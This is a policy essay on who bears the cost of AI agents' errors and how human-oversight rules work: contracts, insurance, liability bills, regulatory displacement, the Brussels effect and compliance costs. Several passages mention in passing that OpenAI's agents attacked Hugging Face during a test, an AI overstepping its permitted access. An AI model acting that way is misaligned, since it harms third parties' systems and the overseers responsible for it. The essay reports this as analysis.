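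The appeals court in Washington focused on future versions of the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory push updates. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a risk of this kind.

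The case is still open. The panel delayed the effect of its ruling (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

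A court victory would not win back the department's business for Anthropic, because the California judge accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had nearly finished replacing Claude in classified work. Anthropic's terms still contain the restriction, but it will no longer limit that work.

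Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its other sales. The department's contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials argue that other developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a ban.

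At least one of Anthropic's rivals still claims to limit military use of its technology. OpenAI says its defense contracts forbid using the technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He has a competitive interest in criticizing OpenAI, but the wording does matter, because a contract could count an officer's approval of 500 targets in a minute as human direction.

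A supplier has more power when the buyer has fewer alternatives. On 1 December 2026, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* reported that Anthropic had opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to American public-sector security teams that pass the company's own verification program. People who know the systems still have to confirm each flaw the model finds and approve the repair, and Anthropic advises managers to set aside more staff for this work. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months.

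### Who carries the risk in a private contract

The law firm Mayer Brown advises companies buying an AI agent to define its powers in the contract. The firm's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests an "authorized action profile" that lists the agent's purpose, the systems it may access, and the actions it may take alone, may take only with approval, and may never take. The customer can also require spending caps, a way to reverse actions, and logs complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did.

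For the kitchen distributor, the profile would make some disputes easy to resolve. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, which the profile forbids, the provider has broken the contract. But if the agent pays a convincing fake invoice for €900, which is below the cap, it has stayed within its profile, and the distributor bears the loss unless the contract says otherwise.

Providers' standard terms are often the opposite of what Mayer Brown recommends. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the updated terms of one of the largest AI developers, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A bank can probably negotiate better terms, but a distributor that pays €2,000 a year will have to accept these or buy elsewhere.

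Putting all the risk on the customer gives the customer a strong reason to supervise the agent, but the provider is often better placed to prevent errors. Suppose a clearer approval screen would cost €100,000 and save each of 1,000 customers €300 a year in wrong payments. The combined savings would cover the cost in four months, but no single customer would spend €100,000 to save €300 a year. A provider that isn't liable for mistakes will build the screen only if buyers can tell that it makes the product safer and will pay more for it.

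A contract between the provider and the distributor doesn't take away a third party's right to sue. If the agent deletes a supplier's invoice, the supplier can sue whichever company the law holds responsible, and the two companies can then argue about which of them should pay.

### Insuring an agent

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a financial reason to care about oversight. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of tricking a distributor's unreviewed agent into paying out €200,000, and a clerk who reviewed the agent's payments would stop 60% of these thefts. The insurer expects to pay €10,000 a year without the clerk and €4,000 with the clerk. If the insurer passes on the difference, the distributor saves €6,000 a year in premiums by spending €3,750 a year on three hours of review a week.

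This only works if the insurer can tell whether the clerk reads the invoices. If it can't, it will charge firms that review invoices the same premium as firms that don't, and full cover then gives the distributor a reason to stop reviewing, since the insurer pays for the theft. The insurer could make the distributor bear part of each loss, but that part would have to exceed €125,000 to make the €3,750 review worthwhile, and a small firm buys insurance to avoid losses of that size.

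Insurers tend to set conditions that are easy to check. A policy might cover a payment above €2,000 only if a named employee approved it, or require the firm to confirm any change of bank details by phone. The insurer can check the records after a theft and refuse the claim if the approval is missing. This discourages firms from removing human approval, but does little to stop a clerk from approving everything.

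Refusing the claim can also punish the wrong person. If the distributor's liability policy is void because nobody approved a payment, the distributor may be unable to pay a supplier who wins a lawsuit against it. For compulsory car insurance, many countries address the same problem by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and then letting it recover the money from the driver.

Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its professional liability policies. Others see a business opportunity in covering AI, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that has written a standard for agents and arranges cover for those that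 pass its tests.

An insurance exclusion doesn't necessarily weaken oversight, because a distributor without cover bears the whole €200,000 loss and so has a strong reason to keep the clerk who oversees the agent. The danger is that the distributor may not read the exclusion until after the theft, and may let the clerk go in the belief that it is insured.

### Liability as an alternative to a mandate

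A firm that must pay for all the harm its agent causes will review an action whenever the review prevents more harm than it costs. It can also choose another precaution. If a €500 payment cap would prevent the same losses as three minutes of review per payment, a rule requiring the review wastes money, whereas a firm facing liability would adopt the cap.

How well this works depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took less care than a reasonable firm would. A court then has to decide whether the clerk's review was effective. If it judges this by what other firms do, the standard can fall as industry practice gets worse, as with Colorado's "commercially reasonable" test. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was, so nobody has to prove what the clerk was doing when she clicked "approve", which inspectors find difficult.

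American law already makes firms responsible for much of what their agents do. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that American law treats a computer program as the user's instrument, and that a contract accepted by an electronic agent can bind a company even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself. Hacking by an agent is harder to fit into existing law, because computer crime statutes generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and a company whose agent broke into a server may have done neither.

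Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. If it passes, both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks into a computer system. The bill targets incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, so it would do little for a supplier whose invoice an agent has deleted. A nonprofit, LASST, has already sued OpenAI over its agents under California's computer access law, and the case may show how far existing law applies.

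The effect of such a law on oversight would depend on the defenses it allows. A small business could be prosecuted for a flaw in a model it had no way to inspect if good supervision is no defense. But if it is a defense, a company may be able to protect itself with a log of quick approvals. A reasonable compromise would be to make developers pay for the damage regardless of fault and reserve criminal penalties for companies that ignored warnings.

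A separate bill with a similar name, the AI AGENT Act, covers agents' identity and how users give and withdraw consent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. It isn't obvious who should pay, since the agent did what she asked. A checkpoint before the booking would take her a few seconds and prevent the dispute.

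Two proposals in Congress would also move liability in opposite directions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would make developers and deployers liable for harm, and includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". According to the committee's summary, people could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn, much as they can sue a carmaker. According to PYMNTS, the RISE Act would shield developers when trained professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. Its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues that developers currently face legal risk even when professionals use the tools responsibly. Her argument is fair for a tool that drafts a document for a lawyer to check, but weaker for an agent that files the document itself.

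### Losses that liability cannot reach

A firm may underspend on human review if its agents could cause losses larger than its assets. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a €5 million loss to outsiders, and €10,000 of review would cut that chance to 0.4%. The review is worth doing because it prevents €30,000 of expected harm. But a firm with only €500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the review saves it just €3,000. Compulsory insurance could fix this, because the insurer would have to cover the full €5 million and would charge less if the agent was reviewed, provided it could observe the review.

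Victims also have to know what happened before they can claim damages. A job applicant seldom learns that an agent misread her CV, and a supplier may blame the post for an invoice that an agent lost. If victims can prove only one loss in ten, even a rich firm expects to pay just €3,000 for every €30,000 of losses it causes. Courts could multiply damages by ten to make up for the cases that nobody brings, but a €50 million award would bankrupt many firms that could have paid €5 million. Requiring firms to keep records of their agents' actions would help victims prove their claims without making insolvency more likely.

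Catastrophic losses are the hardest to insure because many firms use agents built on the same model, so one flaw could cause losses at many of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing €100,000 in a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay about €10 million a year, and almost never more than €13 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers will therefore cap payouts or exclude such failures, leaving the firms and their victims to bear the rest of the loss.

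Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) recommends more research into combining different approaches to liability for agents. The choice between liability and mandates can depend on the action. Liability suits a case where a distributor's agent makes a wrong payment of €900, because the supplier or the bank will notice and the distributor can afford to repay it. A required checkpoint is safer for an agent that could shut down a hospital's computers, because a lawsuit can't bring back a patient who died and the defendant may be unable to pay.

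## Whether strict rules move autonomy elsewhere

A required checkpoint protects a hospital's patients only from agents that the rule covers. If complying with the rule is expensive, some firms will try to run their agents where it doesn't apply. This is displacement, the movement of an activity to a place, sector, product category or user that a rule doesn't cover. In the worst case, it leaves the public with as many unsupervised agents as before.

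### Five ways around a rule

Suppose a country requires a person to review every rejection that a recruitment agent proposes. The firms involved could try any of these routes around the requirement.

| Route | Example | What the firm gives up | What data would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another jurisdiction | The provider moves its developers abroad, or stops selling in the country | Experienced staff, or its customers in the country | Office closures, job advertisements and launch dates by country |
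| An unregulated sector | The provider sells the agent to accounts departments instead | Its recruitment customers | Sales by sector before and after the rule, compared with a country that has no such rule |
| A label outside the rule | The provider calls the agent a "CV formatting assistant" | The chance to advertise what recruiters most want | The agent's permissions, and what customers use it for |
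| Internal use | A developer keeps a new agent for its own staff | Revenue from sales | Computing power used in-house, and internal incident reports |
| Individuals' own agents | A recruiter runs a free agent on her laptop | The employer loses logs, support and a supplier it could sue | Downloads of free models, network records and anonymous staff surveys |

Relabeling a product is often the cheapest way to avoid strict rules because the product hardly changes. Medical software developers already have a similar option, since adding an "approve" button for doctors can help keep a product outside the FDA's device rules.

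In Europe, companies don't necessarily avoid regulation by keeping agents in-house. Under the AI Act, a supermarket that builds a recruitment agent for its own use has the same duties as a provider that sells one. But the Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes into service, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. A recruiter who runs an agent on her own laptop is even harder to regulate. The Act's exemption for personal use doesn't cover her work, but an inspector who examines the supermarket's systems will find no trace of her agent.

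### When moving pays

A firm gains from moving to a jurisdiction with looser rules if weaker oversight saves it more than the cost of the move plus any profit it loses in the regulated market. How much profit it loses depends mainly on whether the rule applies where firms develop an agent or where customers use it.

Suppose complying costs the provider of a recruitment agent €400,000 a year. Moving its office abroad costs €1 million, or €200,000 a year over five years. Customers in the regulated country bring in €900,000 of profit a year before the cost of complying. If the rule applies to agents developed in the country, the provider can move, keep every customer and save a net €200,000 a year. If the rule applies to agents used in the country, moving doesn't avoid the cost of complying. To avoid it, the provider would have to drop its customers there, losing €900,000 to save €400,000, so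 it stays and complies. Foreign providers serving those customers must comply too, so they can't undercut it by avoiding that cost.

Strict rules are more likely to drive firms out of a small market than a large one. If the regulated customers brought in only €100,000, the provider would drop them to save €400,000. Colorado has about 6 million residents and the EU about 450 million, so a provider would lose much less revenue by leaving Colorado.

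The EU applies its AI Act according to where systems are used. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, and systems whose outputs people use in the EU. A Texan company whose AI system ranks applicants for a warehouse in Lyon is therefore subject to the Act. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, but regulators can still act against the employer in Lyon.

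Customers can move too, though most won't. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people don't leave the EU because restaurants there get more expensive, but a hedge fund might move its assets if financial products there got more expensive. They expect the cost of AI rules to affect where manufacturers build new factories more than whether they close existing ones. Office work is easier to move. The bookkeeping firm in the earlier two-firm game needed only a foreign subsidiary costing 2 a month to avoid checkpoints costing 3.

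### Factories and ships

Economists have looked for displacement most thoroughly in pollution control, where critics feared that strict countries would drive dirty factories into "pollution havens". Levinson and Taylor (2008) found that, among 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986, net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in those whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, they estimated that those costs increased net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the total growth in trade. Hanna (2010) studied American multinationals under the Clean Air Act, which imposed stricter rules on some counties than others. The regulated firms increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%, but they did not favor developing countries.

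Displacement within a country may be larger. Greenstone (2002) found that, over 15 years, counties under the strict rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to lenient counties. The national loss was smaller, because some of those jobs moved to the lenient counties and the comparison counts them as both a loss and a gain.

These effects are real but modest, and it isn't clear whether AI agents would show larger ones. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that the industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the hardest to move, which hides a stronger effect among mobile industries. Software is very mobile, so the effect could be larger for AI agents. But pollution rules apply to the factory, so a firm can avoid them by moving the factory and shipping the goods back. Moving would not let a firm avoid a rule based on where customers use its agent.

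Shipping is a closer match because a shipowner can change regulators by filing paperwork. A ship must follow the safety and crew rules of the country where it is registered, and owners can choose a country they have no other connection to. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's tonnage. Owners lose almost nothing by registering there, because their ships can keep the same routes and customers.

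European maritime authorities responded in 1982 by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. Ships have to enter ports to earn money, so a lenient flag no longer guarantees lenient treatment. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) analyzed Swedish inspection records and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by about 63%. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a ship with unusually many faults at one inspection will tend to have fewer at the next. Fewer faults also don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. The inspecting countries also rank flags by their ships' records. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have earned places on the best list, presumably because detentions are bad for a registry's business.

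The equivalent for agents would be to test them where people use them, regardless of certification. An inspector in Lyon could plant faulty rejections in the supermarket's review queue without visiting the provider in Texas. That wouldn't work if the reviewers were in another country and the supermarket could tell which batch was the test.

### Driverless vehicles in California, Arizona and Texas

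The clearest case of a company moving to avoid an oversight rule is Uber's move of its self-driving cars from California to Arizona. In December 2016 Uber began giving rides in the cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent its cars to Arizona, whose governor had invited the company. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier, and the operator, who was supposed to be monitoring the car, had been watching a video on her phone.

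Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. California's permit might not have prevented the crash, because it did not require two people in the car either. The permit cost only $150, so the move can't have saved Uber much money, but it did let Uber avoid California's public reports on how often a driver had to take over.

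California long barred companies from testing autonomous trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds on public roads, while Texas has allowed vehicles with no human driver since 2017. In spring 2025, Pittsburgh-based Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. But busy freight routes and little snow also draw driverless trucks to Texas, so counting trucks in each state doesn't show how many California's rule displaced. The rule moved testing more than development, since several developers kept their engineers in California.

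Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Moving to a lenient state didn't free the company from every demand for a human on board. The two states' rules have since become more alike. In 2025 California proposed to allow tests of heavy self-driving trucks, and Texas passed a law requiring state authorization for commercial vehicles with no driver.

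### Agents withheld from Europe

Companies have delayed several AI agents in the EU. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Europe would "take a while". In July, it launched an agent mode for ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and added them later. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), an opinion piece, reports that technology firms increasingly withhold services from Europeans and blame EU laws.

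The AI Act's oversight duties probably had little to do with these delays, because the duties don't apply yet and won't cover most office agents when they do. Data protection and competition law are more likely explanations, and a company may also launch in its largest market first.

Companies also have an interest in exaggerating how likely they are to leave. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, has warned that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from strict states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The table separates what companies have done from what they or their representatives have said.

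| Case | What happened | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber in California, 2016 | Sent its test cars to Arizona | Documented move |
| ChatGPT's agent mode in Europe, 2025 | Arrived later than elsewhere | Documented delay, cause unclear |
| Tesla's Autopilot in Europe | Tesla removed functions there and kept them elsewhere | Documented separate version |
| OpenAI in Europe, 2023 | Altman said it might leave, then said it wouldn't | Threat, not carried out |
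| Services in strict American states, 2026 | Schruers warned of withdrawals | Warning |

None of these shows a firm moving an agent to avoid human review of its individual decisions. Once the EU's duties take effect, researchers could get better evidence by comparing when high-risk and other agents launch in the EU and in Britain. If only the high-risk agents started launching later in the EU than in Britain, the oversight rules would be a likely cause.

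States also compete for AI companies by relaxing rules. Texas lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licenses, and in 2025 Delaware's legislature asked for a similar program for agents. Utah's prescription pilots cover only patients in Utah, so they add an unreviewed service there without removing review for patients in other states.

### The federal challenge to state rules

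The Trump administration objects that strict states also regulate businesses beyond their borders. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace 50 different ones. Until Congress passes one, the order uses lawsuits and money:

- A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court.
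- States with laws that the Commerce Department calls onerous lose some federal broadband money.
- Agencies consider making other grants conditional on a state not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful outputs.

The order also calls for a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and states' own purchases of AI. A state could therefore still require human review from its own suppliers.

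The president can't repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). But pressure can work without legal authority. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

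In Colorado the challenge reached court in April 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes xAI's complaint that the law would apply to any system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the company developed or used it. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law required unconstitutional discrimination, but neither its argument nor xAI's was about human review.

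Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it. The lawsuit may have hastened this, but the governor had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once. The enforcement freeze the state agreed to in April also covers the new law, including its right to human reconsideration. According to The Legal 500, the freeze shields firms from enforcement for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. That request isn't due until 28 days after Colorado finishes its regulations. A firm could therefore skip the required reconsideration for months after January 2027 without risking a penalty from the attorney general for that period.

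xAI's complaint about reaching across borders could threaten any rule based on place of use, but the Supreme Court has made it harder to win. In 2023 it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. Colorado has a similar argument that it regulates decisions about its own residents.

### The Brussels effect

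Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the way companies often apply EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper than two. Siegmann and Anderljung identify five conditions that make it more likely:

- The regulated market is large, and multinational firms supply it.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Its regulators have the expertise and power to enforce them.
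- Customers keep buying when compliance makes the product slower or more expensive.
- Maintaining two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The EU clearly meets the market size condition. Its ability to enforce its rules is less certain, since the Commission originally expected each member country to need only 1 to 25 extra staff.

The last condition is the hardest for human oversight to meet. Retraining a model on better data changes the product at an early stage, so a firm that has done it for Europe would waste money by keeping the old model elsewhere. But a provider can turn on a human checkpoint only for Europe, as it can for government buyers, much as Tesla limited Autopilot only in Europe. Each review also costs money. If a firm's agent takes 5 million actions a year outside the EU and each review costs €2, extending European review to the rest of the world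 would cost €10 million a year, while maintaining a separate version might cost €100,000.

Siegmann and Anderljung mention both problems, and they leave human oversight off their list of the requirements most likely to spread. Those they do list, such as record-keeping and robustness, could still help overseers outside Europe. For example, a provider that has built detailed logs for Europe has little reason to withhold them from a customer in Brazil.

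Whether EU rules spread abroad also depends on the product. Siegmann and Anderljung expect them to spread for medical devices, because makers usually sell one version worldwide and would have to repeat expensive studies for a second. They are unsure about tools for managing workers. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, predicts that the Brussels effect will be limited overall but is likely on international platforms such as LinkedIn, where separate versions would be costly.

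Most later evidence comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites before and after the law took effect in 2018. Sites, including ones the law did not cover, sent less visitor data to outside technology firms. But removing a tracker costs little and saves no staff, so the result is better evidence for a shared approval screen than for shared review.

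Governments can copy the rules too. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" systems. Colorado, by contrast, replaced a law that resembled the EU's, and the EU postponed the duties in its own law. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to spread but doubt that it will spread the EU's values, because it follows product safety law, which gives fundamental rights only limited protection. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a think tank critical of EU regulation, argues that European digital rules raise costs for firms in poorer countries. The objection has some force for human review, since a clinic with one doctor for 20,000 people may gain more from an unreviewed agent than a German hospital would.

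### Rules that are harder to escape

A rule based on effects applies to anyone whose agent makes a decision about or harms a person in the jurisdiction. It covers cases that a rule based on place of use leaves unclear, such as a company in Manila whose agent deletes the invoice of a supplier in Munich. Providers also can't avoid it by relabeling the agent, because the effect on the supplier is the same. The drawback is that a small company may have legal duties in places it has never thought about. Legislators could exempt companies whose agents affect fewer than, say, 1,000 residents a year, unless the possible harm is severe.

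Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's approval, so a provider needs only one assessment. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that countries that trade heavily with the EU may accept its safety mark without further checks. This makes compliance cheaper, but providers will seek approval wherever it is easiest. If one country requires reviewers to catch 60% of planted errors and another requires 30%, 30% becomes the standard for both. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare eight sets of AI policies and show how much they differ. The EU has binding duties, Singapore relies on voluntary tools, and Japan's AI law has no penalties for private firms. If the EU agreed to mutual recognition with either country, it would have to accept approvals based on commitments that can't be enforced.

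A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states go further. It can prevent displacement even if it is weaker than the strictest state's rule. In the earlier example, a state's rule on development cost the provider €400,000 a year and moving cost €200,000, so the provider gained by moving to a state with no rule. If a federal floor costing €250,000 applied in every state, moving would save only €150,000 and the provider would stay. The floor would also bring some oversight to states that had none.

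Congress has moved towards this idea. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a narrower House proposal in June, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers of the largest models in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text isn't public yet.

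Even the July version would have left states free to regulate the businesses that use AI, so California could still require employers to have a person corroborate dismissals. Laws that regulate developers directly, such as the Illinois audit law, would benefit more from the change. Somebody would still have to decide which laws are more protective. A state that requires fewer reviews but tests the reviewers with planted errors might protect people better than one that requires a signature on everything.

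The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that states may still act faster than Congress. The Democrats' majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Schruers wants one standard for all 50 states, which a floor would not provide. His association claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue projected by assuming that AI adoption would speed up.

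International standards would let a provider build one approval screen and one type of log for every market. That would lower the cost of complying and give the provider less reason to move away from strict rules. But although shipping had international safety conventions before 1982, lenient registries took them more seriously only when port inspectors forced them to.

### Learning from the places that allow more

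Displacement can produce useful evidence. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". If Arizona allows something that California forbids, both can learn from the result. Waymo ran its first driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix and later expanded to California. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips in four cities with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published their methods. The comparison would have been impossible if the whole country had required safety drivers.

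The lenient place doesn't always collect the evidence, however. California required companies to report how often a human driver took over. Arizona did not, so when Uber moved its cars there, it no longer had to report some warning signs that California would have published. The people who bear the risk also may not have agreed to it. A state that wants to attract agents by waiving human review could ask for more in return, such as a public record of errors, compensation for anyone harmed, and a comparison group that still gets the review. A company that expects its agent to do well loses little by accepting those terms.

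## Whether oversight rules protect large firms

Accepting those terms would hurt a small company more than a large one, because a public record of errors and a comparison group cost both about the same. Critics of regulation make a similar argument about oversight rules in general. They argue that the fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The rules that large firms publicly accept therefore weaken their smaller competitors, and the large firms gain.

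### Fixed costs and costs per review

Suppose an approval screen, documentation and an outside assessment cost an agent provider $500,000 a year. A firm with $5 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on these measures, while a firm with $5 billion would spend 0.01%. The figure is plausible for a thorough assessment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to the California Senate's *In The News*. OpenAI provided the access for free, but a small provider that builds on another company's model would probably have to pay for it.

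The cost of reviewing agents' actions depends on how many there are. At $2 per review, a firm with $5 million in revenue that reviews 25,000 actions a year pays $50,000, or 1% of its revenue. If a firm with $5 billion in revenue has handed more of its work to agents and reviews 100 million actions, it pays $200 million, or 4%. But a startup that runs almost entirely on agents could pay a larger share than either.

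The third step of the critics' argument therefore doesn't always follow from the first two. Suppose the fixed cost drives out small providers with a combined revenue of $50 million, and the large firm wins a fifth of that business at a 20% profit margin. It gains $2 million in profit and pays $500,000 in fixed costs. But if it also has to review 100 million actions, it is almost $200 million worse off overall, unless it can raise its prices.

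Recent estimates of what the AI Act will cost come mainly from companies with services to sell. Standard Intelligence's *Compliance costs* estimates first-year costs of €350,000 for a small organization with one high-risk system and €2.88 million for a large one with 25, so the small organization pays about three times as much per system. SoftwareSeni's *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance* estimates that a quality management system alone costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up. The wiki State of AI traces another common figure, €400,000 per system, to a 2021 analysis that predates the final law.

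Most small firms have no high-risk systems and should avoid these costs, according to a European Commission assessment cited by Ireland's Department of Enterprise in *AI Act*.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less, so the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It doesn't have to drive them out of business or lose money in a price war. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

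The strategy is sure to raise the dominant firm's profit if the price at which the firm can sell its original output rises by more than its average cost does. That price rises by c/(1 + d/((1 − m)s)), where c is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more client) and m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy d% less and the small firms offer s% more. With m = 0.5, d = 1 and s = 2, a rule that adds $10 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by $5, so the dominant firm profits if its average cost rises by less than $5. If customers can easily go back to paying bills by hand, so that d = 4, the price rises by only $2.

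A fixed cost of $500,000 doesn't change the cost of serving one more client, so it helps the dominant firm only if some rivals close or never start. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. Human review is a variable cost, and it could favor a large firm with a better approval screen. If the screen lets a clerk earning $30 an hour decide in one minute instead of three, each review costs $0.50 instead of $1.50.

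A company might support an oversight bill because it wants safer agents, weaker rivals, or both. Its position on the bill's details can help distinguish these motives. A company that wants safer agents would probably accept rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors, as well as help for small firms that doesn't weaken protection. A company that wants weaker rivals would probably oppose both and prefer requirements it already meets. Support that follows an accident suggests concern about safety or reputation, while support that follows the arrival of a cheaper rival is more suspicious. Internal documents would be better evidence, but they rarely become public without a lawsuit.

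### Concentration and exit after the GDPR

The best evidence on how extensive compliance duties change a software market comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising services, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly among vendors that use personal data. According to the published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors.

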